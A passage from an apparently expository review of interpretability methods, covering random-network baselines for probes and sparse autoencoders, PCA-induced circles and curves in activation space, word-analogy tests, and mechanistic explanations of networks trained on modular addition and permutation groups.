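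1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation fits.
2. Build B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each of them and record the statistic.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1 to get the p-value.

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a result below 0.05 requires at least 20.

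### Probes on random networks

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, which are simple models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. The first probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to appear in negative reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

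For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The third test used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input. Probes on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, and random layers on top of them lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, with a gap of about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. The later layers therefore add something, but much of the geography is already in the embeddings. Training shaped the embeddings too, so this comparison cannot show how much geography the model learned in total.

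Méloux and colleagues call this kind of test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. In their example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons and outputs 1 if either neuron is 1. Each neuron produces the right output when the other is switched off. A researcher could report either one as the circuit, and a comparison with random networks would not help to choose between them.

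### How sparse autoencoders work

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations x into feature values z, then tries to rebuild x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f sets most of the values to zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|,

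which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 activations per layer, might have 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time.

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves. For an automatic interpretability score, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages, and the score measures the accuracy of these predictions.

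### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

| Version | Layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | the model's original starting weights | original starting weights |
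| Fully re-randomised | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | trained |
| Noise control | trained | a new random vector every time a token appears |

Each autoencoder had 64 features per activation, kept 32 active at a time and learned from 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while the noise control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model.

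Many features of the random models respond to a single word, such as "small" or "tasks". They are easy to describe, and a network needs no training to have them. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature,

H = −Σ p_t ln p_t,

where p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but was usually lower in the random ones. Some features of the trained model responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

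The average interpretability score therefore did not show a difference that another statistic showed. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders did clearly better on trained networks than on random ones, for both one-layer language models and chess models, and they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

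Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. They fixed the decoder (W_dec) at random values in one version and the encoder (W_enc) in another. In a third, the decoder could learn, but every feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has found the right features, all three versions should do much worse than a fully trained one.

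| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near its random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test changes feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that Parisians speak French. The version with a decoder near its random start scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best feature to predict a concept, such as a text's sentiment, a fixed random decoder did as well as a trained one (0.70). With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

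Most of the close matches come from the third version, which is only partly random. Its encoder can learn freely, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length perpendicular to where it started. The result shows that the scores are insensitive to large errors in the feature directions, but not that random features are as good as learned ones. The versions with a fixed encoder or decoder did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

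Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none.

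This is stronger evidence that a good reconstruction can hide the wrong features. It also partly supports the method, because one type of autoencoder worked almost perfectly under favourable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. Another possible defence is that better methods will solve such problems. Méloux and colleagues reply that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls.

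### Untrained language models resemble one another

Random networks can also score highly on similarity measures. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average centered kernel alignment (CKA) was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. They conclude that transformers are similar before training because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar.

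Some of the 0.864 CKA between untrained models may come from the networks' width. They have roughly 1,500 to 5,100 activations per layer, and with 800 inputs, pure noise of that width would have a CKA between 0.66 and 0.86. But the resemblance is real, because untrained models also had a neighbour score of 0.592, when chance would give about 0.006 with k = 5. Width does not inflate this score, and it was higher for untrained models than for trained ones (0.435).

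The trained models' CKA of 0.612 is harder to interpret, because the paper also reports averages for the same models of 0.830 on the easiest problems and 0.897 on the hardest. These groups contain only about 200 problems each, and using fewer inputs raises CKA by chance, which may explain part of the difference.

The comparison cannot show whether trained networks have the same structure as untrained ones, because training could replace the similarity that comes from the architecture with a different one. Researchers have to compare the two directly to find out.

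### Dimensions shared by vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made this comparison for 162 vision models. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 categories of object. For each model, they computed a matrix S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs in the layer before the output, then approximated it as

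S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension that groups certain photographs together, such as pictures of food. Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of every two models one to one. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine similarity to its counterparts in other models, after a correction for chance based on shuffled photographs.

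| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | trained models | 0.047 |
| Image pixels | trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | trained models | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Untrained networks barely reproduced the dimensions of trained models, and pixels did no better than noise. This is good evidence that the dimensions come from training. Yet the untrained networks resembled one another about as much as the trained models did, so the result is compatible with that of Usama and Chang, who compared random models only with each other. At least in vision, the structure that untrained networks share differs from the one that trained networks share.

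The dimensions that recur most often in trained models are easier to interpret. Human raters found no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Trained models with more universal dimensions also predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques better (r = 0.74), but untrained networks showed no such relationship (r = 0.06). The contrast was weaker when the task was to predict which of three objects people would judge the odd one out (r = 0.76 for trained networks and 0.67 for untrained ones). Some of the link with human judgements may therefore come from the architecture and the images.

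These results support the claim that models share dimensions, but not that they converge as they become more capable. A model's average universality barely correlated with its accuracy (−0.04) or its size (0.08). The sharing is also partial, since the highest score for any dimension was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84.

The training task matters as well. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks. The networks that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one that learned to remove noise from images had the least universal. Many of the 162 models learned to classify objects from the same image collection, so their shared dimensions may come partly from their shared task and data.

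### Choosing what to randomise

| What the researcher randomises | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights | Did training produce the structure? |
| All weights except the embeddings | Do the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of layers | Does the structure depend on what that block learned? |
| The axes of a layer, by a random rotation | Do individual neurons have a special role? |
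| The labels, or the pairing of inputs | Would the method score as well if there were nothing to find? |

A control that suits one claim can be useless for another. Gurnee and colleagues needed a control close to a random rotation to test whether individual neurons recur across GPT-2 models. Rotating a layer does not change how well a linear probe can perform, so the same control would be uninformative for the probes on BERT.

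Shuffling the labels tests something different from randomizing the weights. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the film reviews, a probe should be right only about half the time, whether BERT is trained or random. Both versions of BERT would pass this test because their probes would do better with the real labels. Passing shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that training put it there.

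The scale of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 models did. They suggest this is because re-randomising preserved the size of the trained weights. So a trained network could differ from its starting point merely because its weights have grown.

### Real structure without training

A structure in a random network can be real even though the network did not learn it. Suppose that each input is a combination of a few items from a long list, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

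Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active. An autoencoder that recovers those entries has found a real property of the data.

The architecture can contribute too. Heap and colleagues passed random noise through a small untrained network and found that its outputs were nearly as easy to describe with a few active features as outputs from data with a sparse structure. They leave open which explanation matters more in the random Pythia models.

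One way to separate the effects of the architecture and the data is to remove the structure from the input. If a random network still shows the pattern when given noise, the architecture is enough to produce it. If the pattern disappears, it depends on the data. For the interpretability scores, the noise control suggests that they depend on the data, because they fell to near chance when tokens no longer had consistent vectors. However, that control used trained layers, so the same test on random layers would be more direct.

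## Circles, curves and lattices in activation space

Structure in the data may also explain some of the best-known pictures in interpretability. In 2025 Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers lie along a helix. An older claim is that the words man, woman, king and queen lie at the corners of a parallelogram. These shapes are candidates for universality because they recur in models of different designs. But each picture shows only two or three of the thousands of dimensions in an activation space, and the usual method of choosing those dimensions produces smooth curves from many kinds of data, even random data.

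### How principal component analysis makes curves

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks perpendicular directions, called components, by how much the data vary along them, as in the search for shared weight subspaces. Researchers usually plot the data along the first two or three components.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this does to a random walk, in which every step adds a random vector to the current position. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. With steps of length 1, the inner product of the positions after s and t steps is then simply the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The plotted positions depend only on these inner products, so all such walks produce the same picture.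 In a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

cos(πkt/n),

and the squared positions along that component add up to about n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, component k accounts for a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. This is 60.8% for the first component, 15.2% for the second and 6.8% for the third.

If x is the cosine for the first component, the cosine for the second is 2x² − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. A random walk therefore appears as a smooth arch with its points in time order. If the walk ends where it began, the first two components are a cosine and a sine of equal amplitude, and the plot is a circle.

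Earlier researchers plotted the path of a network's weights during training and found that two principal components captured most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances for an image classifier in training resembled those of a random walk with drift. Variance concentrated in a few components is therefore poor evidence that training follows a simple path.

The steps need not be random either. Shinn (2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from data that are smooth in time or space, or that consist of one signal shifted by different amounts, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, point out that very different data sets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to say where a component came from.

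The order of the months around the circle and the circle's roundness are separate pieces of evidence. Twelve points can be arranged around a loop in about 20 million orders, so finding the months in calendar order is strong evidence that months close together in the year have similar activations. The roundness adds little, because PCA tends to produce it whenever similarity declines smoothly with distance around a cycle.

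### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this similarity to the training text. The paper starts with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector. The inner product of two such vectors approximates a logarithm that measures how much more often the two words appear near each other than chance would predict. The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues uses the same logarithm. In Wikipedia, its value for the names of two months depends mostly on how many months apart they are, a property called translation symmetry.

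An example with four seasons and invented numbers shows why this makes a circle. Suppose each season's vector has an inner product of 3 with itself, 2 with those of the neighboring seasons and 1 with that of the opposite season. After subtracting the average vector, PCA finds exactly two components, which have equal variance. They place winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. The circle results from making similarity depend only on distance around the year.

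With more points, the components are still waves. Su-Chan Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, relates PCA to waves in the same way for physical systems on a lattice. Karkada and colleagues also predict the size of each wave. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

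where σ is the distance over which similarity decays, on a scale that makes the year 2 units long. For σ = 1, the once-a-year waves have 3.7 times the variance of the twice-a-year waves. The slowest pair therefore dominates the plot and draws the circle, while the faster ones add ripples. A sequence with two ends, such as the years from 1700 to 2020, gives an open, rippled curve. A weighted sum of a few slow waves is also close to a straight line, which explains why a simple probe can read the year from a model's activations.

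The predicted shapes closely matched those in embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to its chance level. This is because the use of many other words varies with the season, so their co-occurrence with the months still reflects the calendar order. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but number words were not.

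The recurrence of the circle is therefore weak evidence that different models use the same algorithm. Models trained on similar text will share it even if they have nothing else in common, and word embeddings have it without any layers of computation. But unlike most universality claims about networks, this theory specifies in advance which detail matters, as the theory of critical phenomena does. That detail is the symmetry of the co-occurrences, so the theory also predicts where the circle should break down.

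Some of these failures are visible. "May" is also a verb, which shifts its position among the months in word embeddings. In Gemma, where the surrounding words can settle the meaning, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual number of articles. The curve also deviates because Gemma processes years digit by digit, which makes its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar.

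The proofs cover only word embeddings, and they usually predict the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. For large language models, the evidence is that the shapes match. A direct test would be to train a model on text with the seasonal pattern altered throughout, since changing only the months is not enough.

### Parallelograms and word analogies

The parallelogram claim is that the step from man to woman is the same as the step from king to queen, so king − man + woman should land on queen. Karkada and colleagues cite a related explanation for this. If being royal and being female each multiply a word's co-occurrences by their own factor, then the logarithms of the factors add, and so do the vectors.

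The evidence that made word analogies famous was weaker than it looked, because the standard test excluded the three input words as answers. Suppose man is at (0, 0), woman at (0, 0.5), king at (10, 1) and queen at (10, 3). Then king − man + woman is (10, 1.5), and the closest word is king. With king excluded, the test returns queen and the analogy counts as a success, even though the step from man to woman is only a quarter as long as the step from king to queen. The test would return queen even if man and woman had identical vectors.

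Linzen showed in 2016 that this happens in practice. When he allowed the input words as answers, the method usually returned one of them, and for some kinds of question, such as plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the third word already did well. Nissim and colleagues (2020) found that excluding the input words also distorted studies of bias. A system asked to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" has to produce something else if it isn't allowed to answer "doctor". The vectors may still contain consistent directions for gender or number, but measuring those directions requires comparing the steps between paired words directly.

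### Crystals, polytopes and power laws

Interest in more elaborate shapes grew with *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that the features of very small networks form pentagons and tetrahedrons, but warned that this might be partly specific to the toy model. Li, Michaud and colleagues then looked for regular shapes among the features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma-2-2b in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024). The abstract reports "crystals" with parallelogram or trapezoid faces, but the paper says that the first search of the features "found mostly noise".

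They turned instead to the model's activations in its earliest layer, using word pairs with known relations, such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern. These were also far from forming parallelograms, partly because the main direction of variation tracked word length. The shapes became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis, which uses the known relations to find a projection that places steps of the same kind close together and steps of different kinds far apart. But whenever there are fewer steps than dimensions, some projection can pull almost any grouping, even a random one, into tight clusters. A fair control would repeat the projection with shuffled labels or test it on new word pairs. Without such a control, the crystals are weak evidence about activations and hardly any evidence about autoencoder features.

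In the same paper, Li and colleagues report that the features' variances along successive principal components follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. They fitted straight lines to the 100 largest variances on log-log axes and got slopes of −0.47 in layer 12 and −0.24 in layer 0. With these slopes, the variances fall by factors of only 8.7 and 3.0 over the 100 ranks. Many curves look straight over so short a range, as Clauset and colleagues showed for other data. Li and colleagues compared the features with a cloud that has the same spread in every direction, so rejecting that cloud shows only that the features vary more in some directions than in others.

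Their evidence that related features lie close together is better. They grouped features by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch, without using the features' directions, and found that features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. One group responded mainly to mathematics and code. The agreement was much stronger than with shuffled groups or random directions. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that this closeness needs an explanation beyond the usual assumption that features are nearly perpendicular. Co-occurrence is a plausible explanation, though the mathematics for words does not automatically carry over to autoencoder features.

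A dispute about categories shows how easily impressive shapes arise in high-dimensional space. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent categories as polytopes, which generalize triangles and tetrahedrons. They also predict that the vector for a broad concept, such as animal, is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower concept, such as mammal. They tested this on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objected that both results are trivially true in high dimensions, and the longer post of the same name showed polytopes for animal categories in a random, untrained matrix. Any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the shape alone is not evidence of how a model represents animals.

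The right angles can also come from the way the concepts overlap. For example, a broad concept might be the average of six perpendicular word vectors of length 1, and a narrow concept the average of three of them. The inner product of the two averages is 1/6, and so is that of the broad average with itself. The difference between the two averages is therefore exactly perpendicular to the broad concept, whatever the words mean. The answer from Park's team appears in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They confirmed that nonsense categories produce right angles when one contains the other. When they estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the right angles in the nonsense categories disappeared. Using separate sets of words is a much better control for the claim about hierarchy, but it does not support the claim about polytopes. *Hierarchical Concept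 Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the explanation based on language statistics to hierarchies.

### Testing whether a network uses a shape

A circle that comes from the data could still be part of how a network computes. To answer "What month is six months after August?", a model could start at August and move halfway round the circle. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the circle and saw the answers change. But the position also encodes which month the question is about, so changing it would affect any algorithm that uses the month, whether or not that algorithm moves round the circle.

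In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence to distinguish the algorithms. They found that, to work out which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. The addition takes place around layer 18, at the last token of the question. When they copied a small part of the activations there from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Overall, the predicted sums appeared in more than 60% of cases. Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums mean September and would have the same position on a circle of months.

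Other tests support this. Copying activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. The circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The model uses periodic features for the sum, related to those in small arithmetic networks, but their periods are those of decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12. Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

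These findings come from one model, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how it turns 14 into February. The findings show that the model does not use the circle of months to add, but the circle could still matter in later layers.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied such a layer, the 28th, in the same model. They averaged the activations for each answer, drew a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activations from one answer to another either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and compared the resulting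 path with the curve:

| Concept | Deviation from natural outputs: curve | Deviation: straight line | Fit to the curve (R²): path found from outputs | Fit: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model's estimate of a normal distribution. Moving the estimated mean from 300 towards 700 along a straight line in activation space made the predicted distribution much too wide at 500, while moving along the curve in that space preserved the distribution's shape. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied curves that a model uses to determine where to break a line of text.

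The steering results show that later layers respond to positions along these curves, which is compatible with addition in base 10 at layer 18. It is less clear whether the curvature itself matters. The path from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it should produce those answers however the days are arranged. The backward search avoids this problem, but layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer network, where activations and outputs should correspond closely. A useful control would connect the same averages, in the same order, with straight segments. If this path worked as well as the smooth curve, the order of the days would be enough to explain the result, without the circular shape. Another test would flatten the circle while keeping the twelve months distinguishable, then check whether the model still answers correctly.

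## Networks trained on addition and group multiplication

Feucht and colleagues could trace only part of how Llama-3.1-8B adds months. Researchers can check much smaller networks, trained only on arithmetic, almost completely, because they can try every possible input and inspect every neuron. These networks are therefore a good test of the strongest universality claim, that separately trained networks share a mechanism. Even so, research teams have explained the same kind of network in different ways.

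### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number n. For example, 3 + 4 is 2 when n is 5. Small networks trained on part of the addition table often memorise it first and learn to answer the remaining pairs only much later, a delay called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that, after this delay, small transformers use an algorithm that turns numbers into angles and addition into rotation.

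For n = 5, the numbers can sit 72° apart on a circle, with 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle θ and combines the two numbers using

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b,

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b.

Here the results are −0.809 and 0.588, which is the position of 144°, or the number 2. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c). The network can do the same on a second circle, where neighbouring numbers are 144° apart, and add the scores:

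| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with steps of 72° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with steps of 144° | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each circle has a frequency, the number of times the sequence from 0 to n − 1 winds around it. Using several frequencies matters more when n is large. For n = 113, the closest wrong answer on a single circle scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one.

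### From addition to groups

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an associative operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. One member leaves every member it is combined with unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The ways of reordering n objects, called permutations, also form a group, called Sₙ. Combining two permutations means applying one after the other, and the order usually matters.

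A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This is different from a network's representation of an input. For S₃, we can label the corners of an equilateral triangle with the three objects. Each of the six permutations is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for the permutation that changes nothing, −1 for the other two rotations and 0 for the three reflections.

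This provides a way to combine permutations. If ρ(a) is the matrix for a, each possible answer c gets the score

trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹,

which is 2 for the right answer and 0 or −1 for the others. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the cosine score above, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks learn this algorithm for any finite group. They studied seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each, and found signs of it throughout. In one network trained on the 120 permutations in S₅, two matrix representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores.

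However, the networks varied across 50 seeds in which matrix representations they used and how many. Most used the "sign" representation, which is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Some used others. Chughtai and colleagues therefore found evidence for weak universality, in which networks learn circuits from one family, but against strong universality, in which they all learn the same circuits.

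### Clocks and pizzas

Even networks trained on modular addition may not all use the same algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the trigonometric algorithm the "clock" and describes another, the "pizza", which averages the two numbers' positions on the circle.

For n = 5, the pairs 3 + 4, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 all have the answer 2. Their midpoints lie 0.81, 0.31 and 1.00 from the centre of the circle, but all on one line through it. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest to the midpoint. This takes absolute values, which a pair of ordinary neurons can compute, whereas the clock has to multiply activations. The pizza's score for answer c is

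|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The extra factor makes the right answer score lower when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues used this effect to distinguish the algorithms in networks trained with n = 59. In a transformer with attention fixed at a constant value, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In an ordinary transformer, the scores depended much less on the distance between the numbers. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention increased, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

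This comparison covers only networks that arrange numbers in circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls such circles a robust regularity and cites seven studies. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their strict criterion for a circle, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. Some of the others placed numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves.

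Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed the difference between the two algorithms. They analysed a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong's team had published, using each neuron's total before negative values were set to zero. They grouped the neurons by frequency and applied principal component analysis to each group. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs filled a disc when plotted on those components. Averaging produces a disc, whereas a true clock would put every pair on the edge of a circle. They concluded that the clock does not occur naturally.

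This is good evidence that the two networks share a geometry at that step. Their output scores can still differ, as Zhong and colleagues measured, because later steps can process the same disc differently. The geometry also depends on the architecture. A network that kept the two numbers' vectors separate instead of adding them formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ experiment by Chughtai and colleagues but explained the results differently. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the case of the one-dimensional sign representation.

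Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. In S₅, the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup. Combining each of them with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5. Five such cosets divide the group according to where object 1 ends up.

Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two permutations in a row move object 1 to place 5. The earlier permutation moves object 1 to some place k, and the later one moves the object in some place j to place 5. The combined permutation therefore moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. In an example from Stander and colleagues, one input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j, and the other contributes the negative of the value for k. The total is zero only when j = k. A second neuron with reversed signs detects the negative totals that the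 first would miss. Neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place can identify any permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value reduced the error. These results fit the coset explanation, and Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits it equally well.

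Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the two explanations describe different properties of the same neurons. In the triangle example, the horizontal position of corner 1 after a permutation has both properties. It is a combination of matrix entries, as the first explanation requires, and it depends only on where corner 1 ends up, so it is constant on cosets, as the second requires. In trained networks, they found sets of vectors that the matrices only swap around, like the triangle's corners. They also worked out how the neurons combine, which neither earlier explanation had fully specified.

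Their account explains why the standard representation of S₅ appeared much more often across the 50 seeds than a variant that also has four dimensions. The standard representation's smallest set of such vectors has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs 5², or 25, neurons. The variant's smallest set has 10, so it needs 100 neurons.

### Turning explanations into guarantees

Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds every other score and how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 and the differences can shrink that lead by at most 8, the real network must be right, but the method can't guarantee this if they can shrink it by 12. A good explanation makes the proof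 faster than testing every input because it shows which inputs the network treats alike.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅. Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to test every input. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network. This is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and they concede that theirs may have been too pessimistic.

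Their explanation also gave no guarantee for about half of the networks. Many of these didn't match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. But all the networks had neurons that fitted both earlier descriptions, so a property can recur in every network without explaining how every network computes its answers.

The proofs also cast doubt on the evidence from the earlier interventions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, they got qualitatively similar results. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results were only weak evidence for it.

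### Universality at a higher level of description

Describing the algorithm more abstractly can also reconcile rival explanations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares clocks and pizzas to two programs that search a network in the same order but store their data differently.

McCracken and colleagues base their abstract algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem. For n = 15, each number from 0 to 14 has a unique pair of remainders after division by 3 and 5. To add 6 and 8, we can add their remainders separately, which gives 2 and 4. The only number below 15 with those remainders is 14. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. A prime such as 59 has no cosets of this kind, so they propose approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's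 circles. Which numbers are close together depends on the circle's frequency, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

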